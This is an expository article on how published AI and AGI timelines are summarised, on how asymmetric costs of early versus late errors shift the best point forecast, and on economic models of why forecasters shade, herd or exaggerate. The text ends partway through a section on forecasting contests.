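# Asymmetric losses and strategic shading in published AI timelines

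## Point forecasts, probability distributions and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has several competing definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties it to doing most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes how, over five years, AGI forecasts moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Some leaders of AI companies now expect AGI within one to four years.

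Almost nobody who forecasts AI timelines claims to know when advanced AI will arrive. A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of dates, some close and some many decades away, but has to give an interviewer or a minister a single year. That year depends on the forecaster's beliefs, how the forecaster summarizes them, and sometimes the consequences of being wrong for the forecaster or the audience.

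### The milestone

Two people who name different years may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, which can differ widely. The table shows five milestones that recur in published timelines. The first three come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the Automated Coder, and in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the next two. The last two come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

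| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 from three authors |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
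| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI does virtually all tasks better than top human experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median of 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Median of 2116 |

The survey's two medians lie 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound almost alike.

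Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast its effects. A computer scientist can therefore predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. AI may spread much faster, because companies can deliver software immediately over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

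The term "AGI" can refer to very different thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Seven weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still put AGI two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A good part of the gap between the two timelines comes from how AGI is defined.

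The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, but once inside it they may be unable to agree on when they entered.

### Who publishes timelines

Surveys ask large numbers of AI researchers for probabilities or dates. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone and score them once the answer is known. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues point out that the platform has to define AGI by checkable criteria, which set a lower bar than many other definitions.

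Modelling groups work from measured trends. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, for instance, estimated when AI developers would command computing power comparable to the brain's, and arrived at a median around 2050. The August update by Lifland and colleagues contains a much simpler calculation, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the three authors, estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A model's output can differ from its author's own forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was November 2027,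 because he also weighed other methods and evidence.

Company leaders mostly give dates in interviews and essays, and rarely attach probabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. A month later he added that comparable systems would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Sceptics, scenario writers and independent researchers also publish dates, some with full probability distributions.

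### From a spread of dates to one year

A forecaster who does not know the date can still attach a probability to every possible date. Those probabilities together make up the forecaster's predictive distribution. A point forecast is a single number, such as one year, given in place of the whole distribution. Four kinds of summary matter for what follows:

- A quantile is the date by which the event will have happened with a stated probability. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, then the end of 2027 is that forecaster's 10% quantile.
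- The median is the 50% quantile: arrival is as likely before it as after it.
- The mode is the single most likely year.
- The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability.

For a symmetrical distribution with one peak, the mean, median and mode coincide, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster publishes. Forecasts of AI arrival, however, are lopsided. Ord describes the distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10% quantile fell in 2027, and the 90% quantile fell after 2050. Ord remarks that a listener told "four years" would take that to mean something like three to five.

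Statisticians call the long stretch of late dates a right skew. It arises partly because an event that has not yet happened cannot arrive in the past but has no latest possible date. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also skews the forecast. If the remaining work would take ten years at today's pace, doubling the pace brings the date five years closer, while halving it pushes the date back ten years. Progress may also stall for lack of computing power, money, new ideas or public consent. In the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Eli Lifland's 10% quantile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90% quantile October 2070. The early end is about two and a half years before the median, and the late end is almost 41 years after it.

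A long tail pulls the mean away from the median and mode. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival in five years and a 10% chance of arrival in a hundred, the median and mode are both five years. The mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 years, even though the forecaster assigns no probability to arrival at that time.

If the same forecaster replaces "in a hundred years" with "never", the mean is no longer a date, because no finite number can represent "never" in the average. This is true even if the probability of "never" is only one in a thousand. The median is still five years. In general, if the probability of "never" is π, quantiles below 1 − π are still dates and those above it are not. The forecaster could average only over the cases in which the event happens, but in the example this lowers the mean from 14.5 years to 5 even though the forecaster has become more doubtful that the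 event will happen. For this reason, people who forecast AI arrival mostly report medians and other quantiles.

Many published dates are also conditional. The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who thinks a slowdown is quite possible would have to move the dates later before using them as unconditional predictions.

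### Too early and too late

A forecast is too early if it names a date before the event happens, and too late if it names a date after. If AGI arrives in 2031, a forecast of 2027 will have been too early and one of 2050 too late.

The statistic a forecaster publishes determines how often they should expect to be too early or too late. Someone who publishes a median should expect to be too early half the time. If Kokotajlo had published the mode of his early-2026 distribution as his forecast, he would have had a 73% chance of being too early, by his own figures.

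People can tell that a forecast was too early once the named year has passed without the event, but they can't tell that one was too late until the event happens. Ord observes that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

### Why a published year may differ from the median belief

One reason a published date can differ from a forecaster's median is that the forecaster honestly chose to report another summary, such as the mode. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. That November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts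 have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists four newspapers that had mistakenly compared the old mode with the output of a newer model run with Lifland's median settings, not Kokotajlo's. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast did change, with his median moving from 2028 to December 2030.

Another reason is an honest response to the unequal harm of being too early and being too late. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should name a later date when asked when the eruption is most likely, but should say next year when asked when the evacuation plan must be ready, because a plan that is ready too early does far less harm than one that is ready too late. Both answers come from the same beliefs. Ord thinks a fair amount of the public disagreement over timelines is like this. People who stress that the world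 could change within a few years often mean that this is likely enough, and important enough, to plan for, while others stress that 10 or 20 years is more probable. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100.

The third reason is shading, which means publishing a number that differs from what one believes because of the consequences of publishing it. A forecaster who shades towards the consensus is herding, and one who shades away from it to stand out is exaggerating. An early date may help a company raise money or help a campaigner win attention. A late date protects a forecaster from looking foolish when an earlier year passes without the predicted event. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry about prediction markets, where traders with stakes in AI companies might move prices to influence what people say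 about timelines.

Shading differs from the two honest reasons in that the forecaster would answer the same question differently in private. The mayor would give the same answer, but a chief executive who believes 2032 and announces 2028 as a best guess would not. Outsiders seldom know the private answer, and a year published without a label such as "median" or "date to be ready by" is consistent with all three explanations.

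A forecast can also miss through honest error, when the forecaster publishes a sincere belief that turns out to be wrong. Recent AI forecasts include many possible examples. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, Todd included, had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. *AI 2027* at first missed in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues then calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor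 of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance. Because the group erred in both directions within a year and published the errors itself, honest error seems a more likely explanation than strategic shading.

A single miss is weak evidence of anything, since even an honest median turns out too early half the time. Telling shading from error takes many forecasts of events that have since happened, and AGI offers at most one such event, whose date people already dispute. Economists, stock analysts, weather forecasters and doctors have much longer records, which bear on whether forecasters shade and in which direction. Two further questions do not depend on anyone's motives. One is which single number a forecaster should publish when too-early and too-late forecasts do different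 amounts of harm. The other is what governments and other institutions should do with published timelines.

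## How the costs of error move the best point forecast

Ord's mayor needs the evacuation plan ready well before the most likely date of the eruption. Economists and statisticians calculate how far to move such a date using the forecaster's predictive distribution and a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible forecast error would be. For every date the forecaster could name, they average the loss over all the dates on which the event might happen, weighted by probability. The best point forecast is the date with the lowest average loss.

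Most of the calculations below use one invented forecaster, who believes that the wait for AGI follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the natural logarithm of the wait is normally distributed. The median wait is 6 years and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, so the forecaster sees about a two-in-three chance of a wait between 2.2 and 16.3 years. The mode is 2.2 years and the mean is 9.9 years. A lognormal wait cannot be negative, and it has a long tail of late dates, as published AI timelines do.

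### Equal costs in both directions

Academic forecasters most often measure themselves by squared error, under which a miss of four years costs sixteen times as much as a miss of one. If the forecaster names f years and the wait turns out to be T, the cost is (f − T)². Its average is

(f − mean)² + variance.

The expected squared error of a point forecast f is the variance plus the squared distance between f and the mean. The choice of f does not affect the variance, so the best f is the mean, 9.9 years. The forecaster thinks there is a 69% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. Squaring penalizes large misses heavily, so the small chance of a 30- or 50-year wait makes the best forecast later than the median.

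Under absolute error, every year of error adds the same loss. Moving the forecast f one day later adds a day of error if AGI will have arrived by f and removes a day if not. Moving later therefore lowers the expected loss as long as AGI is more likely to arrive after f than before it, so the best forecast is the median, 6 years.

A cruder rule gives the same penalty to every miss beyond some margin and none to closer ones. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best forecast under this rule is the midpoint of the window, twice as wide as the margin, that holds the most probability. The invented forecaster should say 3.0 years if the margin is two years either way and 2.4 years if it is one. As the margin shrinks to zero, the best forecast approaches the mode.

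Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, objected that prediction theory considered only squared costs. Granger argued that costs in business and economics are seldom squared and often differ between the two directions of error. The paper also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a forecaster whose costs are symmetrical does not need to adjust the forecast for them. One version of this result, which Gneiting restates, requires the predictive distribution to be symmetrical with a single peak. AI timelines don't meet that condition, so two people who share a belief and weigh early and late errors equally can still publish dates 3.9 years apart because one squares the errors and the other does not.

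### A different cost for each year too late and too early

Now let each year of too-late error cost a, and each year of too-early error cost b. Economists call this lin-lin loss, because the cost rises in a straight line on each side. Writing E for the average over the predictive distribution, the expected cost of naming f is

a × E[years by which f is too late] + b × E[years by which f is too early].

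Move f one small step later. With probability P(arrival by f), AGI will already have arrived, and the step adds cost at rate a. Otherwise the step saves cost at rate b. The best date is the one at which the two effects balance:

a × P(arrival by f) = b × (1 − P(arrival by f)), which gives P(arrival by f) = b / (a + b).

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, and the ratio of the two costs fixes which one. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the same rule and point out how little work it takes: draw the curve of cumulative probability and read off the date. (Their a is the cost of the too-early error, the reverse of the notation here.)

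If being a year too late is three times as bad as being a year too early, then b / (a + b) is 1/4, and the invented forecaster should name the 25% quantile, which is 3.1 years. If it is nine times as bad, the forecaster should name the 10% quantile, 1.7 years. If being too early is three times as bad, the forecaster should name the 75% quantile, 11.8 years. In January 2027, a forecaster with the same beliefs in all three cases would therefore name 2030, 2028 and 2038, while the median falls in 2033.

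The table gives the average cost of five possible forecasts under three sets of error costs. One unit is the cost of a one-year error in the less costly direction.

| Forecast | Equal costs | Too late costs 3 times as much | Too early costs 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years (mode) | 7.9 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| 3.1 years (25% quantile) | 7.4 | 8.0 | 21.7 |
| 6.0 years (median) | 6.8 | 9.6 | 17.4 |
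| 9.9 years (mean) | 7.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 11.8 years (75% quantile) | 8.4 | 18.7 | 14.9 |

Small departures from the best forecast add little to the average loss. If forecasting too late is three times as bad as forecasting too early, the best forecast is 3.1 years, and choosing 2.2 years instead raises the average loss by about 2%. Adopting the 11.8-year forecast, which suits someone with the opposite asymmetry, would more than double it.

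When forecasters publish quantiles, readers can use them as the best point forecasts for different error costs. For a reader who shares the beliefs in Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder, the best single date is the 10% quantile, June 2027, if too-late errors cost nine times as much as too-early ones. It is the median, January 2030, if both cost the same, and the 90% quantile, October 2070, if too-early errors cost nine times as much.

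### Costs that grow faster than the error

Under lin-lin loss, the ratio between the two costs is the same for a one-year miss as for a ten-year miss. Sometimes large errors in the harmful direction are disproportionately bad. A preparation that starts a year late may still be useful, while one that starts ten years late may be worthless. The economist Hal Varian proposed a loss function with this property in a 1975 study of real-estate assessment. Economists call it LINEX, because the cost grows roughly linearly on one side and roughly exponentially on the other. For a forecast f and an outcome T, the cost is proportional to

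exp(k(f − T)) − k(f − T) − 1.

When k is positive, a forecast that is too late incurs a larger loss than one that is too early by the same amount. With k = 0.25 per year, the late forecast's loss is 1.2 times the early one's for a one-year error, about 2 times for a four-year error, and 5.5 times for a ten-year error.

Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives the general solution. The average cost is

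exp(kf) × E[exp(−kT)] − k(f − E[T]) − 1.

It is lowest where its slope in f is zero, which happens when exp(kf) × E[exp(−kT)] = 1. Taking logarithms,

f = −(1/k) × log E[exp(−kT)].

For a normal distribution this simplifies to

f = mean − k × variance / 2.

A second forecaster's belief is normal, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 4 years. With k = 0.25, the best forecast is 10 − 0.25 × 16 / 2 = 8 years. If forecasting too early is worse than forecasting too late, k is −0.25 and the best forecast is 12 years.

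The simplified formula holds only for normally distributed beliefs. Applied to the lognormal forecaster, it would give a date 11 years in the past. The general formula gives 5.1 years, a little before the median.

With the sign reversed, the lognormal forecaster has no best date. The general formula then needs the average of exp(0.25 × T), which is infinite. Between a wait of 100 years and a wait of 200, the forecaster's probability density falls by a factor of about 18 while exp(0.25 × T) grows by a factor of about 72 billion, so later dates add more and more to the average, without limit. Every date the forecaster could name has an infinite expected cost, and a later one always looks better. The mean also becomes infinite when a forecaster allows some chance of "never". In both cases the result depends entirely on the far tail, about which the forecaster knows least. Nobody's real costs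 multiply by billions between year 100 and year 200, so the infinite average is a reason to distrust the exponential at long range. Lin-lin loss gives this forecaster a finite date for any ratio of costs.

### More uncertainty, larger shifts

Under either loss function, the forecast shifts more when the forecaster is less certain. For normal beliefs, Christoffersen and Diebold show that the lin-lin shift grows in proportion to the standard deviation and the LINEX shift in proportion to the variance. If the second forecaster's standard deviation doubles from 4 years to 8, the LINEX forecast drops from 8 years to 2. The lin-lin forecast, with too-late errors weighted three times as heavily as too-early ones, drops from 7.3 years to 4.6.

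A forecaster can therefore change a published date without changing their median estimate for AGI. Suppose the lognormal forecaster keeps a median of 6 years but grows more confident, so that the standard deviation of the logarithm falls from 1 to 0.5. If too-late errors are three times as costly as too-early ones, the best date moves from 3.1 years to 4.3. Readers would probably conclude that AI progress had slowed.

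A fixed correction does not solve the problem. Christoffersen and Diebold compare the best forecaster with one who always applies the same adjustment, set for an average level of uncertainty, and find that the fixed adjustment does worse than none when uncertainty is low enough. A habit such as "always say two years earlier than I think" has the same weakness.

### Forecasts that look biased

A forecaster who names the 25% quantile expects to be too early three times out of four. Over many forecasts the record would look badly biased, even though each forecast was the best available. Zellner wrote his 1986 paper to make this point to economists, who often treated a nonzero average error as proof of irrational forecasting.

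When the forecast is for a single event, a forecaster whose beliefs and costs stay the same can look like someone who never learns. Suppose the lognormal forecaster, who treats too-late errors as three times as costly as too-early ones, names a date 3.1 years away, and it passes without AGI. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, applying the same rule to the remaining part of the distribution gives a new date 2.1 years later. If that date passes too, the next is 2.2 years away, and the one after that 2.4. At the start, the forecaster thinks there is a 42% chance that the first three dates will all pass without AGI. In that case, more than seven years would have gone by, with AGI always forecast to be two or three years away.

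This defence is easy to abuse, since some ratio of costs would excuse any run of errors in one direction. Zellner accepts that past errors alone cannot show whether a biased record reflects an unusual period, irrationality or a sensible response to lopsided costs. If forecasters state the ratio or the resulting quantile in advance, others can check their forecasts against it. For a stated quantile of 25%, about a quarter of the forecast events should happen by their named dates. Economists have also tried to infer forecasters' costs from long records of their errors.

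### When nobody names the summary

Since one belief can justify many dates, nobody can fairly score a point forecast without knowing what the forecaster was trying to report. Gneiting shows this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day.

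The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. When the error is divided by the forecast, the optimist has the lowest score, at 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. The pessimist and the optimist each beat the statistician on one measure even though they know nothing about the market and the statistician knows everything that can be known about it. A fourth forecaster with the statistician's knowledge, who picks the best number for each score, beats or equals all three on these measures.

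The same happens with the wait for AGI. If two people share the lognormal belief and one publishes the mean and the other the median, the median has the lower expected absolute error (6.8 years against 7.6) and the mean has the lower expected squared error (168 against 183), even though neither person knows more about AI than the other.

Gneiting recommends that, before anyone answers, the person asking either announce the scoring method or name the summary wanted, such as the median. The scoring method must then be one where forecasters expect their best score from reporting that summary of their true beliefs. Squared error works for the mean, absolute error for the median, and lin-lin loss with the right ratio for any other quantile.

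In 2009 Gneiting did not know whether any score makes the mode the best point forecast. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) reports later proofs that none does for the general class of continuous distributions with one highest peak. Some scores come close, because the midpoint of the most likely narrow window approaches the mode as the window shrinks. A forecaster who publishes only a modal year has still chosen the summary that is hardest to check.

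Most questions about the future don't specify which summary of the possible outcomes to give. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?", and the mean, median and mode are all reasonable answers. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 replies with actual earnings. They could rule out rational reports of the mean or the median, but not of the mode, which suggests that people were giving their most likely income. The answers of younger people with below-median incomes fitted none of the three. GDP forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff, however, were consistent with the mean and inconsistent with the median and the mode. This makes sense because those forecasts come largely from economic models, which generally produce means. Ordinary people and professionals may therefore report different summaries when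 a question doesn't specify one.

AI timelines have this problem too. The year in *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which puts the year at roughly the 20% quantile of arrival dates. The AI Futures Project later admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made it harder for newspapers to compare the same statistic across forecasts.

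If someone forecasts "six years" without saying which summary of their belief it is, a reader cannot tell whether they think AGI by 2032 is likely or unlikely, even knowing that the belief is lognormal with the spread used above. Six years could be the median itself. If it is the mean, the median is 3.6 years. If it is the 25% quantile, chosen because too-late errors are three times as costly, the median is 11.8 years, and if it is the mode, the median is 16.3 years.

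With many forecasts and their outcomes, a reader can estimate the unstated summary. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019) give a method in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*. In the simplest case, they look at how often the outcome falls at or below the forecast. If it does so 30% of the time, whatever else the forecaster knew when making the forecast, the forecasts behave like 30% quantiles. Their method also allows the quantile to change with circumstances. They applied it to the same Federal Reserve GDP forecasts and found a tendency to overstate when extreme outcomes were expected. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who considered only the mean, the median, the mode and mixtures of them, had found those forecasts consistent with the mean. The conclusion therefore depends on which summaries the reader considers.

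Schmidt and colleagues also prove that a reader can infer the summary from a forecaster's record but not the loss function behind it, because many loss functions lead to the same summary. Someone who reliably names 25% quantiles may be penalized three times as heavily for errors in one direction as in the other, or may simply like to give a date by which the event has a one-in-four chance of happening. For AGI there is no record of repeated outcomes, so a reader cannot estimate even the summary and has to ask the forecaster.

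Publishing the whole distribution avoids the ambiguity. A proper scoring rule then gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Choosing such a rule still involves a judgement about which errors are worse. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares a normal forecast with twice the true variance to one with half of it. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, favours the wider forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole cumulative curve with the outcome, favours the narrower one. In data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, the choice between the two scores changed the ranking of the leading teams.

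Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, propose a score with a parameter that explicitly penalizes errors on one side more heavily. Honest reporting remains the best policy at every value of the parameter. Their example is a policymaker who has to act if employment falls below some level, and who therefore minds an optimistic forecast more than a pessimistic one. An evaluator could use such a score to penalize too-late timelines more heavily without giving forecasters a reason to distort what they report.

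### Real costs and real decisions

Few costs rise in proportion to the years of error, but Gneiting sets out a theorem by which the years in lin-lin loss can be replaced with any increasing function of years, and the same quantile remains the best forecast. If costs depend on the ratio between the forecast and actual number of years, so that saying 2 years when the truth is 4 is as bad as saying 10 when it is 20, the invented forecaster still names 3.1 years. The function can also level off, so that errors stop getting worse after a few decades. The rule then still works when there is some chance of "never", as long as the quantile it calls for is a date.

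The rule breaks down when the ratio between the two costs depends on the size of the miss, as it does under LINEX loss, or when the cost depends on when AGI arrives. An error of two years probably matters more if the true wait is three years than if it is thirty, since there is less time to recover. One way to express this is to divide each error by the true wait, which gives the percentage error that many businesses use. Early and late errors of the same size still count equally for any given arrival date, but the invented forecaster's best answer falls from 6 years to 2.2 because short waits now get most of the weight. Gneiting warns businesses that percentage error favours severe underforecasts for this reason. Dividing by the forecast instead gives 16.3 years, although both scores sound like neutral measures of relative error.

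A wrong date causes losses only when somebody acts on it. Gneiting presents the point forecast as a special case of a decision, in which the possible actions are the same as the possible outcomes. For most users of AI timelines they differ. A government, for example, chooses budgets and laws, and a student chooses a degree. Their losses depend on what they do and how long it takes to work, so two users who believe the same forecaster will often need different dates. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to provide the whole predictive distribution, since the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations.

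A forecaster who adjusts a single published date for the harm that errors would do to the audience risks having the audience make the same adjustment again. Suppose the invented forecaster publishes 3.1 years out of concern for readers who must not be late. A careful reader with the same concern mistakes 3.1 years for the median and moves it earlier by the same rule. The reader then prepares for AGI in 1.6 years, though the forecaster sees only a 9% chance of AGI by then.

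## Why forecasters may publish something other than what they believe

Forecasters may want to protect their readers from a late warning, but they also have interests of their own. Clients pay more for someone who seems well informed, and newspapers and leaderboards reward whoever comes closest to the outcome. Some forecasters also want the public to act. Each of these interests can lead forecasters to shade their published timelines, and readers who understand the incentive can sometimes correct for it.

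Suppose the public evidence points to AGI in 2045, with a standard deviation of 12 years. Economists call this shared belief the prior. One forecaster also has private evidence, such as unpublished test results or a better model of AI progress, that on its own would point to 2033. If the public and private evidence are equally precise, the honest forecast is 2039, halfway between them, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 years. All distributions in this example are normal, so the mean, median and mode are the same date, and any gap between what the forecaster believes and publishes comes from the forecaster's incentives.

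### Reputation

In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen study forecasters who want people to think them well informed. The audience hears a forecast, later sees what happened, and uses both to judge how good the forecaster's private evidence was. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honesty isn't the best strategy for these forecasters, even though the honest forecast is the most accurate one on average.

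Suppose the consensus date is 2045 and a forecaster's private evidence points to 2033, so the forecaster expects the truth to be around 2039, halfway between them. If the forecaster publishes 2039, an audience that expects honesty can work out that the private evidence pointed to 2033, and will judge the forecaster by how far that date is from the truth. The evidence will probably look about six years too early, so the forecaster would look better if the audience thought it had pointed to 2039. An honest forecaster with evidence pointing to 2039 would publish 2042, halfway between 2039 and 2045, so our forecaster publishes 2042 too, which is closer to the consensus. If the private evidence had pointed later than 2045, the same incentive would have made the published date earlier than the forecaster believed.

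An informed audience would expect this and infer from 2042 that the evidence points to 2033. But then the forecaster would want to publish 2043.5, the date someone with evidence for 2039 would now publish. If the audience adjusts again, the forecaster moves to about 2044. Whatever exact rule the audience uses to infer the evidence from the published date, the forecaster gains by departing from it.

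Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the forecaster never fully reveals the private evidence in equilibrium, where the audience reads forecasts correctly and the forecaster has no reason to change them. One equilibrium has only two messages, which amount to "earlier than 2045" and "later than 2045". In the example, the audience would take the first to mean about 2038 and the second about 2052. A forecaster whose evidence points to 2033 sends the same message as one whose evidence points to 2044. The audience's interpretation is right on average, but the standard deviation of its beliefs about the date falls only from 12 years to 9.9, compared with 8.5 after an honest forecast. In another equilibrium, the forecaster always says the same thing and the audience learns nothing.

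This audience eventually sees the outcome, but with AGI it may have to judge forecasters for years before there is one. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the prior, which is 2045 here. Knowing that their forecasts will later be checked against the outcome discourages them from doing so.

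That conclusion assumes that forecasters know no more about their own skill than the audience does. Forecasters who know that their evidence is good have a reason to exaggerate. Well-informed people's honest forecasts tend to lie further from the consensus, so distance from it looks like skill. According to Marinovic and colleagues, the pull towards the consensus dominates when public evidence leaves the outcome very uncertain, because forecasters then gain little by standing apart, and exaggeration dominates when public evidence is precise.

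An audience that has to choose between forecasters may also encourage honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must pick one of two speakers, an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. The judge has weak information that can rule out some claims. If it rules out only one speaker's claim, the judge picks the other speaker. If it rules out neither, the judge's best policy is to favour the more extreme claim. The quack is tempted to make a moderate claim because it is more likely to look plausible, and favouring extreme claims removes that advantage. The expert can then do no better than tell the truth. If the judge tosses a coin instead, the incentive to make moderate claims returns.

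Hörner and Onuchic find that the expert still tells the truth when the expert's knowledge is imperfect, but the quack then leans towards moderate claims. Preferring bold timelines is therefore not necessarily a mistake for readers who first discard the implausible ones.

### Following earlier forecasters

In the reputational model above, a forecaster can drift towards the consensus without having seen anyone else's forecast. Another explanation of herding involves people who act in turn. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investment decisions to protect their reputations. In their model, some managers are smart and get useful evidence, others are dumb and get noise, and nobody knows who is which. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides on the paper, explains the key assumption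 that smart managers see parts of the same truth, while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Two smart managers therefore tend to be wrong together, so a shared mistake may be bad luck, while a manager who is wrong alone is probably dumb. This leads the second manager to copy the first and share any blame.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding needed this correlation between smart managers' evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. Suppose the public evidence gives a 60% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2035, and each forecaster has independent private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first forecaster's evidence points to "not by 2035", and they say so. Everyone now puts the chance of "not by 2035" at 78%. The second forecaster's evidence points the other way, which brings their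 own estimate back to 60%. "Not by 2035" is still more likely than not, so the best way for the second forecaster to look well informed is to claim evidence for it.

The second forecaster would therefore say "not by 2035" whatever their own private evidence showed. The third would learn nothing from the second's forecast and would face the same choice, as would everyone after that, so a hundred forecasters could agree based on one person's evidence.

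An honest forecaster may also defer to earlier forecasts because they contain information, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call statistical herding. This can look the same as herding to protect a reputation if forecasters answer only yes or no, but the two differ when forecasters can give probabilities. An honest second forecaster would publish 60%, and readers could infer that the second forecaster's private evidence conflicted with the first's. A forecaster protecting a reputation would avoid 60% because it would reveal evidence that was probably misleading.

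### Contests

Many forecasters compete for a place at the top of a ranking. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, has typically rewarded the most accurate forecaster in its twice-yearly economic survey with an article. In their 2006 paper on professional forecasting, Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which a very large number of people forecast at once and the one closest to the truth wins. With so many contestants, only an exactly correct forecast wins, and everyone who made it shares the prize. The expected prize for naming a date is therefore proportional to

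(probability that AGI arrives on that date) / (share of rivals who will have named it if it does).

If all the rivals are honest, their forecasts cluster around 2045, because each of them gives some weight to the public evidence. Our forecaster's chance of being right is highest at 2039. Publishing a year earlier barely lowers that chance but noticeably reduces the number of rivals the forecaster would have to share with, so the forecaster moves away from the consensus. If the public and private evidence are equally precise, the best reply to honest rivals is to ignore the public evidence and publish 2033.

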